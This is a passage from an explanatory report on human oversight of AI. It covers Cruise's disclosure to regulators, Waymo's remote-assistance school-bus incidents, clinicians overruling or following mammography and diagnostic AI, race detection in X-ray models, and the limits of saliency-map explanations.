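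Cruise and California's Department of Motor Vehicles disagree about what the department saw. In Luu's summary, the department maintains that Cruise showed it only part of the accident, without the dragging. Cruise says it played the full video, or tried to, in its meetings with regulators. The department suspended Cruise's driverless licence on 24 October.

Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors, reviewed more than 200,000 documents and concluded that the evidence to date did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. But it criticized Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach" to disclosure (Fortune, 2024). According to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*, the firm also faulted staff for not pointing out the dragging even when transmission problems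 kept regulators from seeing it.

The inquiry was not fully independent. Smith points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. But the report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length, and Cruise (2024) acknowledged in a filing that an administrative law judge in California had ordered it to submit the report with a proposed settlement.

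Cruise later admitted to submitting a false written report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal penalty under a deferred prosecution agreement, which puts the case on hold while the company meets certain conditions. It is hard to prosecute a company for playing a video over a bad connection, and easier when it has left something out of a signed description. Regulators should therefore ask for both the full recording and a written account of what it shows, and then watch the recording without the company in the room.

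### A question from an empty car

When a driverless car meets a situation its software cannot settle, it can use remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives it information or advice while it keeps driving itself. That person must rely on the pictures and data the car sends. Remote workers also help after accidents. When a car run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, a worker in Michigan phoned the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The child reported minor injuries.

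Eleven days earlier, another worker in Michigan had answered a prompt from a Waymo car in Austin, Texas. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. A school bus had stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The empty Waymo, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the prompt, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

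The car had acted correctly until a worker's advice led it to pass the bus. This is close to a wrongful override, except that the car had requested the advice. The NTSB has not yet published what the worker could see, so it is too early to blame the mistake on a poor view. Five human drivers also passed the bus, presumably with a better view than the worker had.

The question was also badly designed because it combined two questions. A worker could have answered "No" because they thought the vehicle was not a school bus, or because they recognized the bus but missed its lights. Asking about the bus and the lights separately would have made the mistake easier to catch and to diagnose later. The car could also have stayed stopped whenever its own sensors gave strong evidence of flashing lights, though it would then sometimes have blocked traffic for no reason.

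Waymo had already had trouble with that trade-off. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses. A software update in August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus drove on because the software wrongly identified them as blocking it. Waymo corrected the software on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and reported no collisions.

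A camera on the bus would film a driverless car stopping and then going, and the footage would look much the same whether the car made a bad prediction or a remote worker gave it a bad answer. Investigators can tell these errors apart only from the car's log and the worker's messages, and each error needs a different fix. The November update changed the software so that the car would not put clearing the way ahead of waiting for the bus, but this doesn't stop a worker from wrongly answering that there are no active signals.

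The violations continued after the update. Austin's school district had documented 19 before Waymo filed its recall in December 2025, according to an email to Waymo from Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office. At least three more happened in Austin, two in January 2026 and one in March. Schools in Atlanta have recorded six. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The public does not know how many of the incidents involved a remote worker.

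*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has received no school-bus citation since March. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation is cited only if somebody notices it. The NTSB is still investigating and has added an incident from 25 March, according to Talk1370. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months. School Bus Fleet reports that a US Senate investigation has raised wider concerns about companies' use of remote assistance.

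### What the rules make companies record

Uber's log was detailed because its engineers wanted the data for development. Federal guidance from 2017 listed data recording as one of 12 safety elements for automated vehicles, but the NTSB notes that the guidance was voluntary.

State and international rules go further. A California law of 2012 requires a self-driving car to store its sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, in a form that nobody can overwrite, and the company to keep that data for three years. UN Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021 and covers cars that can keep themselves in a motorway lane, requires the car to record when the system is switched on or off and when it signals the driver to take over.

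The UN record is useful for deciding who was driving, but it would not have revealed the changing labels in Tempe. The California record probably would have. But it covers only the time before a collision, so it would have missed Cruise's car dragging the pedestrian afterwards. Companies often store more than the law requires, as Cruise did, but they decide how much more.

Reporting duties have a similar gap. An NHTSA standing order requires companies to report certain crashes, and the agency's Santa Monica investigation began with such a report, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The school-bus investigation did not begin with a crash. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists "Media Reports" as the investigation's origin, although Waymo's monitoring had picked up the first known case more than three weeks earlier.

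The Austin bus at least had its own cameras, including some on the stop arms that photograph passing vehicles, so there was an independent record. That record can prove that the lights were flashing, but not what the worker in Michigan saw before typing "No".

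## Doctors who overrule or follow an AI reading

A radiologist who checks an AI's reading of a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, has the same image the AI had and can enlarge any part of it, whereas the worker in Michigan may have had a poor view of the school bus. But the radiologist may still be unable to see the AI's evidence, because the AI may react to a pattern too faint for a person to recognise. The radiologist then looks at the area the AI has marked, sees ordinary tissue, and has to decide whether to call the woman back for more tests.

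### Ninety-three correct warnings

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. Two readers, either radiologists or specially trained radiographers, examine each mammogram and say whether they would recall the woman. If they disagree, a further reading, called arbitration, decides. Some centres also arbitrate cases in which both readers want a recall.

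Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested replacing the second reader with Google's mammography AI. They used mammograms from two London centres, mostly from 2016, and knew which women had developed cancer within 39 months. After exclusions, they analysed 45,602 women. One arm used the original two readers' recorded decisions, and the other combined the first reader's decision with the AI's. Then 22 present-day readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases from both arms. In the AI arm, they saw the boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas, but no score for how suspicious each area was.

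The table shows the share of cancers caught and the share of healthy women correctly cleared (the specificity) in each arm. In the "Before" figures, a woman counts as recalled if either reader wanted to recall her.

| | Two humans, before | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
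| Cancers that surfaced between screenings (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next round (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Arbitration in the AI arm spared roughly 3,900 healthy women a recall. The final result was about as accurate as two human readers and would take an estimated 36% less reading time at one centre and 44% less at the other. But before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged about a third of the cancers that were found later, and the arbitrators dismissed most of those flags.

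For 93 women with cancer, the pairs overruled the AI's recommendation to recall them for more tests. The original screening had found only 13 of these cancers. Another 28 were found between screenings, and 52 at the next round.

In some of these 93 wrongful overrides, the doctors may have been right about the area the AI had marked. Specialists had marked where the cancer was, or where it later appeared, in 84 of the women. In 36 of those, the AI was right to recommend a recall but had boxed the wrong place, so a pair of doctors who looked inside the box and found nothing had judged the box correctly. In 24 women the AI had marked only the cancer, so the override looks like a plain mistake. In 20 it had marked the cancer along with other areas, and in four women with more than one cancer it had found one and missed another.

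The same problem affects claims about how early an AI can detect cancer. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's system on the mammograms of 115,973 women. It flagged 25% of those whose cancer surfaced before the next screening, but marked the precise lesion in only 58% of the cases it flagged. As RSNA's *AI Catches One Third of Interval Breast Cancers* explains, scoring the whole examination gives an AI credit for a mark unrelated to the cancer.

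The pairs also overruled the AI on 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it had flagged. In total, 96% of their overrides were right, but cancer is rare, so even random overrides would mostly have been right. A more informative measure is how much more often they rejected the AI's false alarms than its correct alarms, which the paper's percentages allow us to estimate roughly.

| Women the AI flagged | Number | Overruled |
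|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at the original screening | about 332 | 13 (4%) |
| Cancer found later | about 105 | 80 (76%) |
| No cancer | 3,124 | 2,307 (74%) |

The pairs almost never rejected a flag on a cancer that human readers had originally been able to see. They rejected the AI's flags on the later cancers about as often as its flags on healthy women. Their *d′* for these cases, a measure of how well they could tell the two groups apart, was close to zero, partly because so many of the boxes were in the wrong place.

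Telling these readers to trust the AI more would therefore have been a poor remedy. If they had accepted every flag, they would have recalled 93 more women with cancer and 2,307 more healthy women, or about 25 healthy women for each woman with cancer. If we count only the 48 women in whom the AI is known to have marked a cancer correctly, the ratio rises to about 48 healthy women for each woman with cancer. The actual recalls in the AI arm included about four healthy women for each woman with cancer. A screening programme might still decide that the extra recalls were worth it.

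### Does it matter who raised the flag?

The London pairs knew which marks came from the AI and may have discounted them for that reason. The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD offers some evidence on this. Two radiologists and an AI independently read the mammograms of 54,991 women, and a panel discussed every case that any of them had flagged. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, sorted the panel's decisions by which of the three had flagged the case.

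| Flagged by | Cases | Recalled by the panel | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| Two radiologists | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

The panel recalled three times as many women flagged only by a single radiologist as women flagged only by the AI, but found half as many cancers among them. The panel seems to have undervalued the AI.

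A high cancer rate among the recalled women doesn't quite show that the panel was too strict. Suppose that 86 of the women the AI flagged had visible signs of disease on their mammograms and the other 1,800 had none. A panel that recalled only those 86 would have chosen well, and its good choice would explain the high rate. To show that the panel was too strict, we would need to know how many of the other 1,800 women had cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers concede that the AI's flags may simply have involved less obvious signs, and they planned to check for cancers that surfaced later.

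In the table, the panel's decisions look worse for the cases where the AI found nothing. Among women flagged by both radiologists but not by the AI, the panel recalled 360 and found nine cancers. It could have given more weight to the AI's negative readings, but it might then have missed some of those cancers.

Some extra suspicion of an AI can be useful. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave second readers marks made by either an AI or a radiologist, and identified the source in only half the cases. The odds that readers would correct a mistake were about twice as high when the AI had made it. Knowing the source raised the correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%. The readers also dismissed 13 marks that the AI had placed correctly.

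### Thirty-second reviews in Aberdeen

The London and French readers worked on old images, so their decisions affected nobody, but in Aberdeen an AI's flags led to women being recalled. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the GEMINI study of 10,889 women, who all had the usual double reading. Staff saw the AI's result only if it indicated a recall and the human readers had decided against one.

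This happened 1,345 times. After another look, staff recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. These 11 cancers were in addition to the 106 that routine screening had found. Arbitrators had already reviewed four of the 11 cases without the AI's opinion.

Most of these reviews (63%) took no more than 30 seconds. That is close to the 20 seconds that an Israeli officer said he spent on each of Lavender's targets, but the Aberdeen reviewers had something to compare the AI's answer with. When they did not recall a woman, their reason was usually that nothing notable had changed since an earlier mammogram (53.6%) or that the marked area had benign features (30.2%). Reviewers also found three of the 11 cancers in these short reviews. Longer reviews led to a recall more often, but doubtful cases probably take longer anyway, so a minimum reviewing time might achieve little.

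The reviewers had to look at 122 flags for each extra cancer. Alerts are easier to take seriously when a system raises fewer of them. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a programme in which a "safety net" alert appeared in fewer than 1% of examinations. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of 2,233 alerts, and these led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 11 alerts shown. But a system that raises fewer alerts also misses some faint cancers. In Aberdeen, a stricter setting would have missed one of the 11 extra cancers.

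### When the AI marks nothing

When an AI misses a cancer, readers can become more likely to miss it too, even when they have the whole image. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten NHS readers as they examined 60 cases, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The researchers had chosen many cases that the AI got wrong. For the 14 cancers it had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also fixed their gaze on fewer points per second (0.44 with AI, 0.47 without).

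But the AI's false alarms did not mislead the readers. Their specificity rose from 21% to 39% for the 14 healthy women it had wrongly flagged. The researchers interpret the missed cancers as automation bias, and the eye movements fit that interpretation, although a drop of about 6% seems small beside the loss in sensitivity. The readers may instead have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would also have led them to miss more cancers and clear more healthy women. Because the AI was always used in the second round, these figures alone can't rule that out.

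Other experiments have found both benefits and harms. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and their accuracy improved. A narrower search helps if the AI has marked the right place. In an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions misled radiologists. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggested category was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

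### A heart-sound classifier that failed

The radiologists in Dratsch's study received a fairly constant mix of good and bad advice. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) studied an AI that got worse while people were using it. They asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Participants read beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but the researchers had set its advice to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten.

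In the first block the participants were right 81% of the time. They would have done better by copying the AI, but they sometimes overruled its good advice. In the last block the same people were right only 58% of the time. There were only two possible answers, so every mistake in that block meant following the AI's bad advice.

Half of them had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's answer, and could then change their minds. In the last block, this group was right 52% of the time, barely better than chance, while the group that saw the AI's answer first was right 65% of the time. The researchers had expected classifying first to protect people. The group's unaided judgement had not deteriorated, and their initial answers were right more often than their final ones.

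The researchers tentatively suggest that the participants lost confidence in themselves faster than they lost trust in the AI. Someone who believes a system is 96% accurate has a reason to blame their own ears when they disagree with it. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, though 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

In the last block, the AI was wrong every time, which is unrealistic, and the pictures of the sound came from a different recording. With 24 people in each group, the experiment is also weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it does show that judging first does not guarantee safety.

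### Judging first and changing one's mind

Cognitive forcing means making people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three versions with 199 members of the public, who had to find and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a picture of a meal. Some had to answer before they saw a simulated AI's suggestion, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. When the suggestion was wrong, 48% of answers followed it under these conditions, compared with 64% when the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. Forcing also raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing only partly offset the harm from wrong suggestions.

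Judging first can also make people stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who gave a provisional diagnosis first were less swayed by the AI's flags. After seeing the flags, they revised only 70 of 10,560 judgements, about 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed. They kept most of their judgements even though the AI alone was more accurate (94%, compared with their 90%).

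The heart-sound participants gave up their own view too easily, while the veterinary radiologists hardly ever did. A doctor's first opinion is useful as evidence alongside the AI's reading, but when the two disagree, someone has to decide which to believe, and the doctor who has just committed to one may not be the best person to do it. Screening programmes keep the two readings separate and send disagreements to other people, which seems wiser, as long as those people have additional information.

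In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane advises trainees to form their own reading before opening the AI's, and to write down every disagreement in one line. He argues that after a year the notes will show where the tool fails in their own department, though this works only if someone also finds out whether the trainee or the AI was right.

### What settles a disagreement

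Earlier mammograms are the quickest source of new evidence. Google's AI did not analyse them, so they gave the readers in London a partly independent check. But earlier mammograms can also mislead. The pairs overruled the AI's recall of 93 women who had cancer. Of these women, 75% had earlier images, compared with about half of all the women in the AI arm who went to arbitration. Warren and colleagues suggest that the readers may have seen no change, or may have discounted the AI because they knew it had not analysed the older images. An area that looks the same as it did three years ago is usually harmless, but presumably some cancers change too little for anyone to notice.

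After a recall, doctors can do a more decisive test by taking a tissue sample, which a pathologist examines under a microscope. This settles whether the women they test have cancer, but nobody takes samples from the women they decide not to recall. The Swedish researchers could therefore count the cancers among 86 of the cases that only the AI flagged, but not among the other 1,800.

Without such a test, a claim that an AI detected something people cannot see is hard to confirm. Fritzsche, Kara-Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling earlier detection of spinal lesions in CT imaging with artificial intelligence*, report 12 malignant lesions that their company's AI had marked on old scans and that a radiologist could not find unaided. On average, the AI's mark came 228 days before a radiologist reported the lesion. However, most of the patients in the study had no tissue result, and five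 of the 12 had no later scan to confirm the diagnosis. In 85 of the 200 scans that the AI had flagged, it had marked a place other than the lesion in question.

Screening decisions can also be judged by whether cancer appears later. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. According to AJMC, cancer surfaced after a clear screening in 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000. The trial was designed to show that AI support was no worse than standard reading, and it did. This is strong evidence because it covers the combined work of the AI and the radiologists, including every AI flag that a radiologist wrongly dismissed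 or wrongly believed.

A later cancer diagnosis can't show whether the AI was right about any one woman. In the London data, the AI marked something on the mammograms of about 7% of healthy women. If its marks had nothing to do with cancer, it would also have marked about 7%, or 26, of the 371 women whose cancer came to light later. It marked 105, which is far too many for chance, so it was detecting something real. But any one of the 105 could be among the 26 expected by chance, and her diagnosis would be the same whether or not the AI had seen her cancer in 2016. Comparing the position of the AI's box with that of the cancer helps, but even if they match, the reader who dismissed the mark may have made a reasonable decision based on what was visible at the time.

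People do not automatically learn from outcomes. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians used an AI that wrongly classified some patients as especially sensitive to a treatment. The patients' recoveries showed that the classification made no difference, yet the physicians still rated the treatment as more effective for the "sensitive" group, even in an experiment where the treatment had no effect on anyone. To catch this kind of error, someone has to count the outcomes and compare the groups.

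By the time the cancers have been counted, the system or the images it receives may have changed. In 2023, Kelly and colleagues ran Google's AI in the background at two London services, with a threshold based on images from 2016. At one service, the AI flagged 11.3% of women, while the first human reader flagged 3.8%. They reset the threshold after about two weeks. It would have been unreasonable to wait 39 months for the cancers to appear before doing so.

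*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the radiologist Paola Clauser as advising every institution to regularly test its AI on a separate set of images representing its own patients. Such a test can expose a failing system without relying on anyone to notice during a busy day, though it would not resolve a dispute about a particular woman's mammogram. Ten recordings with known diagnoses would have been enough to expose the heart-sound classifier's failure in its final state, which 30 of the 48 participants did not notice even when asked.

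## X-ray models that detect race, and what explanations reveal

When a doctor dismisses a faint mark flagged by an AI on a mammogram, it can take years to find out whether the AI had detected anything. Race is a clearer test of whether a model can detect what experts cannot see, because hospitals often have a record of how patients describe their own race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained ordinary image-recognition models to tell from a scan whether patients had described themselves as Black, white or Asian. The models were very good at this, although radiologists generally assume it is impossible. After about 20 experiments, the researchers still could not say what the models were detecting.

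The researchers measured accuracy by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model scores a random Black patient, for example, higher than a random patient who is not Black. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For identifying Black patients from chest X-rays, the AUC was between 0.94 and 0.99. It was still at least 0.96 on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training images. It was 0.81 for mammograms, and 0.87 and 0.90 for chest CT scans from two new sources.

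### Looking for the signal

Gichoya and colleagues tested a range of possible explanations for how the model detects race, using two approaches. They checked whether a feature such as body size could predict race on its own, and whether hiding a feature such as bone stopped the model from detecting race.

| Suspected clue | What the researchers did | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Predicted race from body-mass index alone | 0.52 to 0.55 |
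| Breast density | Predicted race from density and age alone | 0.61 |
| Disease | Predicted race from the diagnoses alone | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Several together | Predicted race from age, sex, disease and body size | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Bone density | Clipped the brightest parts of the X-ray | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Image quality | Added noise | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Image quality | Blurred the image | 0.64 to 0.72 |

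No single part of the body seemed to hold the signal either. The models could usually predict race almost as well from a ninth of the image as from the whole. They also did better than chance on images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels. When the researchers filtered out everything except fine detail, the models still performed well, even though the radiologists on the team could not tell that the pictures were X-rays.

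These results rule out the simplest explanations, but some of the results are weaker than they look. The researchers acknowledge that clipping the brightness may have left some bone visible. When they trained a model on data in which disease was equally common in each group, its AUC was only 0.75. Disease may therefore account for part of the signal, but a smaller training set could also have lowered the AUC, since balancing a dataset usually means discarding images.

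Later work suggests that the way hospitals take X-rays helps models detect race. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that technical settings affect the prediction, and that correcting for them reduces the tendency to miss disease in some groups. One factor is whether the beam passes through the chest from front to back, as it usually does with a portable bedside machine, or from back to front. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, also cite a 2023 experiment by Burns and colleagues, who predicted race using only a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey. But Gichoya's models worked even on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment, so differences between machines can't fully explain how models detect race.

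The finding holds less well for heart ultrasounds. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes models that predicted age and sex well from these scans but predicted race less accurately, and their race predictions did not carry over well to other institutions. The models seemed to predict race by detecting other characteristics that happened to differ between the groups.

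### Whether the diagnosis depends on race

A model that can detect race does not necessarily use race to diagnose disease. Gichoya and colleagues wrote that AI models "appear to make use of this capability", but none of their experiments tested that. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) shows that models for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans can use race and sex as shortcuts when the training data is deliberately unbalanced in both. MIT News (2024) reports a correlation in chest X-ray models, where those best at predicting demographics also had the largest gaps in accuracy between groups.

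Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tried to measure directly how much diagnoses depend on race. An image model turns each X-ray into a list of numbers, and a simpler program makes the diagnosis from that list. The researchers subtracted the part of the numbers that predicted race, retrained the simpler program and checked how much worse its diagnoses became. Race had been easy to read from the numbers (average AUC 0.83), but removing it lowered the diagnostic AUC by only 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to read (0.774), yet removing it lowered the diagnostic AUC by 0.018, 12 times as much.

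This suggests that the diagnoses hardly depended on race. But the subtraction removed only the part of the signal that a weighted sum could detect. A more flexible network could still predict race from what was left, with an AUC of 0.91.

Groups can also receive unequal care even when a model ranks their images equally well. A hospital has to choose a threshold, the score above which a result counts as positive. If one group's scores run higher overall, that group will have more false alarms and fewer missed diagnoses. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models at each of two US hospitals. None of the models showed a significant racial difference in AUC, which measures how well a model ranks images. But at one hospital, 107 models had significantly different false alarm rates across racial groups, with a median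 gap of 12 per 100 healthy X-rays between the groups with the most and the fewest. Among patients under 40 there, the models typically raised 28 false alarms per 100 for white patients and 13 for Hispanic patients, but they caught 70% of white patients' findings and 50% of Hispanic patients'.

The gap persisted even when the part of the model that processes the image had random weights and so had learned nothing about race. The hospital might reduce the gap by changing the threshold, although Lotfinia and colleagues did not try this. A doctor reviewing one X-ray at a time could not notice the problem, because a missed finding in a Hispanic patient looks like any other missed finding.

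### How a heat map works

Many developers try to show doctors what a model reacted to by laying a saliency map, or heat map, over the image. The basic version asks how much the model's score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. If *f*(*x*) is the score for an image *x*, the brightness of the map at pixel *i* is

*s*ᵢ = |∂*f*(*x*) / ∂*x*ᵢ|.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, the left with brightness *x*₁ = 0.1 and the right with brightness *x*₂ = 0.9, and the model's score for pneumonia is 4*x*₁ + *x*₂. The derivatives are 4 and 1, so the map shows the left pixel as four times as important as the right one. But the left pixel contributes only 0.4 to the score of 1.3, while the right one contributes 0.9. The map correctly shows how a small change in each pixel would affect the score, but it is a poor guide to how much each pixel contributed.

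In a real network the derivatives differ from image to image, and the method has many variations. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the maps for several slightly noisy copies of the image. All of these variations show only location, so if a map highlights the lower left lung, the doctor still doesn't know whether the model reacted to fluid, a shade of grey or a wire lying across the chest.

A map should at least depend on the model it is supposed to explain. This can be checked by replacing the model's weights with random numbers. If the weights 4 and 1 become 0.5 and 3, the left pixel should go from four times as bright as the right one to a sixth as bright. A method that merely traces the outlines in the image would produce the same map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) and found that plain gradient maps passed, while some popular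 methods that produced sharper maps failed.

Another test is whether the map marks the place an expert would. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025) reports how seven radiologists judged the maps from a model that diagnoses a muscle disease. The maps scored between 0.05 and 0.41, depending on the radiologist, on one measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The radiologists complained of "very broad and generic" highlights, some of them in the wrong place. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned toward distrust.

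A map that agrees with an expert is plausible, but it may not be faithful to what the model used. Imagine a model that diagnoses a collapsed lung by spotting the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. A faithful map would mark the drain and so disagree with the expert, while a map that marked the lung would agree and hide the fault. The random-weights test does check faithfulness, but it is easy to pass, since a map can change along with the weights and still be wrong.

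A more demanding check is to cover the marked area and run the model again. Gichoya and colleagues did this with their race detectors. The AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or higher, so the maps had missed part of the signal. The researchers concluded that the maps did not help explain how the models recognised race.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

In a 2023 study, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether image explanations protect clinicians from bad advice. They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to judge cases of acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they saw the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, then estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause.

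They first judged two cases alone and were right 73.0% of the time. Then they judged three cases with advice from a normal AI model and three with advice from a model that the researchers had made systematically biased. About half the participants also saw image explanations.

| Advice | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
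| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost because of the biased model, and that difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the study does not rule out a moderate benefit.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, so the fault was visible. To act on it, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, realize that bone has little to do with pneumonia, and then discard the advice and start again. The case file already contained most of what a clinician needed.

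### Later experiments

More recent results are similar. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) showed 33 physicians several kinds of explanation. 88% of them said it was important for an AI to explain its diagnosis, and the physicians preferred a box around the suspicious area combined with a written report. Across all the methods, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses. In an experiment in the 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was too small to be statistically significant.

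Overall accuracy can hide the effect of explanations on how people handle wrong advice, so it helps to count decisions on right and wrong advice separately. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) did so in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, with 240 people who judged the prices of used cars. Written explanations made people follow the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Their decisions still became more accurate overall, presumably because the AI was usually right. Pricing cars is very different from radiology, but as in Jabbour's experiment, the explanations did not clearly protect people against bad advice. In a study of hospital rosters, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants liked the explanations and spent more time looking at them, but accepted about as much of the advice as before.

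One good result does support the use of explanations. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues (2024) in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays with an AI's help. They were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI added a heat map, and they were better at both following correct predictions and overruling wrong ones.

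The difference may lie in what the map highlighted. A radiologist who looks at the marked spot can often judge whether a lesion is there. When the map highlighted the biased model's bone-density cue, the clinician had to work out what was wrong with the model as well as diagnose the patient. A map of a race signal spread across the whole X-ray would not direct the radiologist to any particular area.

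### Other kinds of explanation

A counterfactual image shows how the scan would have to look for the model to change its answer. The doctor can compare it with the original and see, for instance, that the heart is smaller in the altered version. In an experiment covered by the 2026 review, 118 people without medical expertise understood and trusted such images more than two kinds of heat map, though trust is only useful when the model is right. Counterfactuals can make an unseen feature visible if the software exaggerates the change enough, but if the feature is a faint texture, the two images may look identical to the doctor. The software may also change something else by accident.

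A model that uses named concepts comes closer to translating its evidence for doctors. It first estimates features they have words for, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and then bases its diagnosis on those estimates. A doctor can check each estimate against the X-ray and dispute it. But this works only for features that have names, and the number for "enlarged heart" may still carry information about something else. Mishra and colleagues describe earlier work in which showing people the concepts made them agree with the model more but did not make them more accurate. Their agreement tracked the model's actual performance only when they could correct the concepts themselves.

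Some systems show the doctor similar past cases with their confirmed diagnoses, without naming the feature or showing where it is. The diagnoses are useful if the cases are similar in a way that matters. But the model may have matched them because the same portable machine took all the images, and the doctor could easily miss that.

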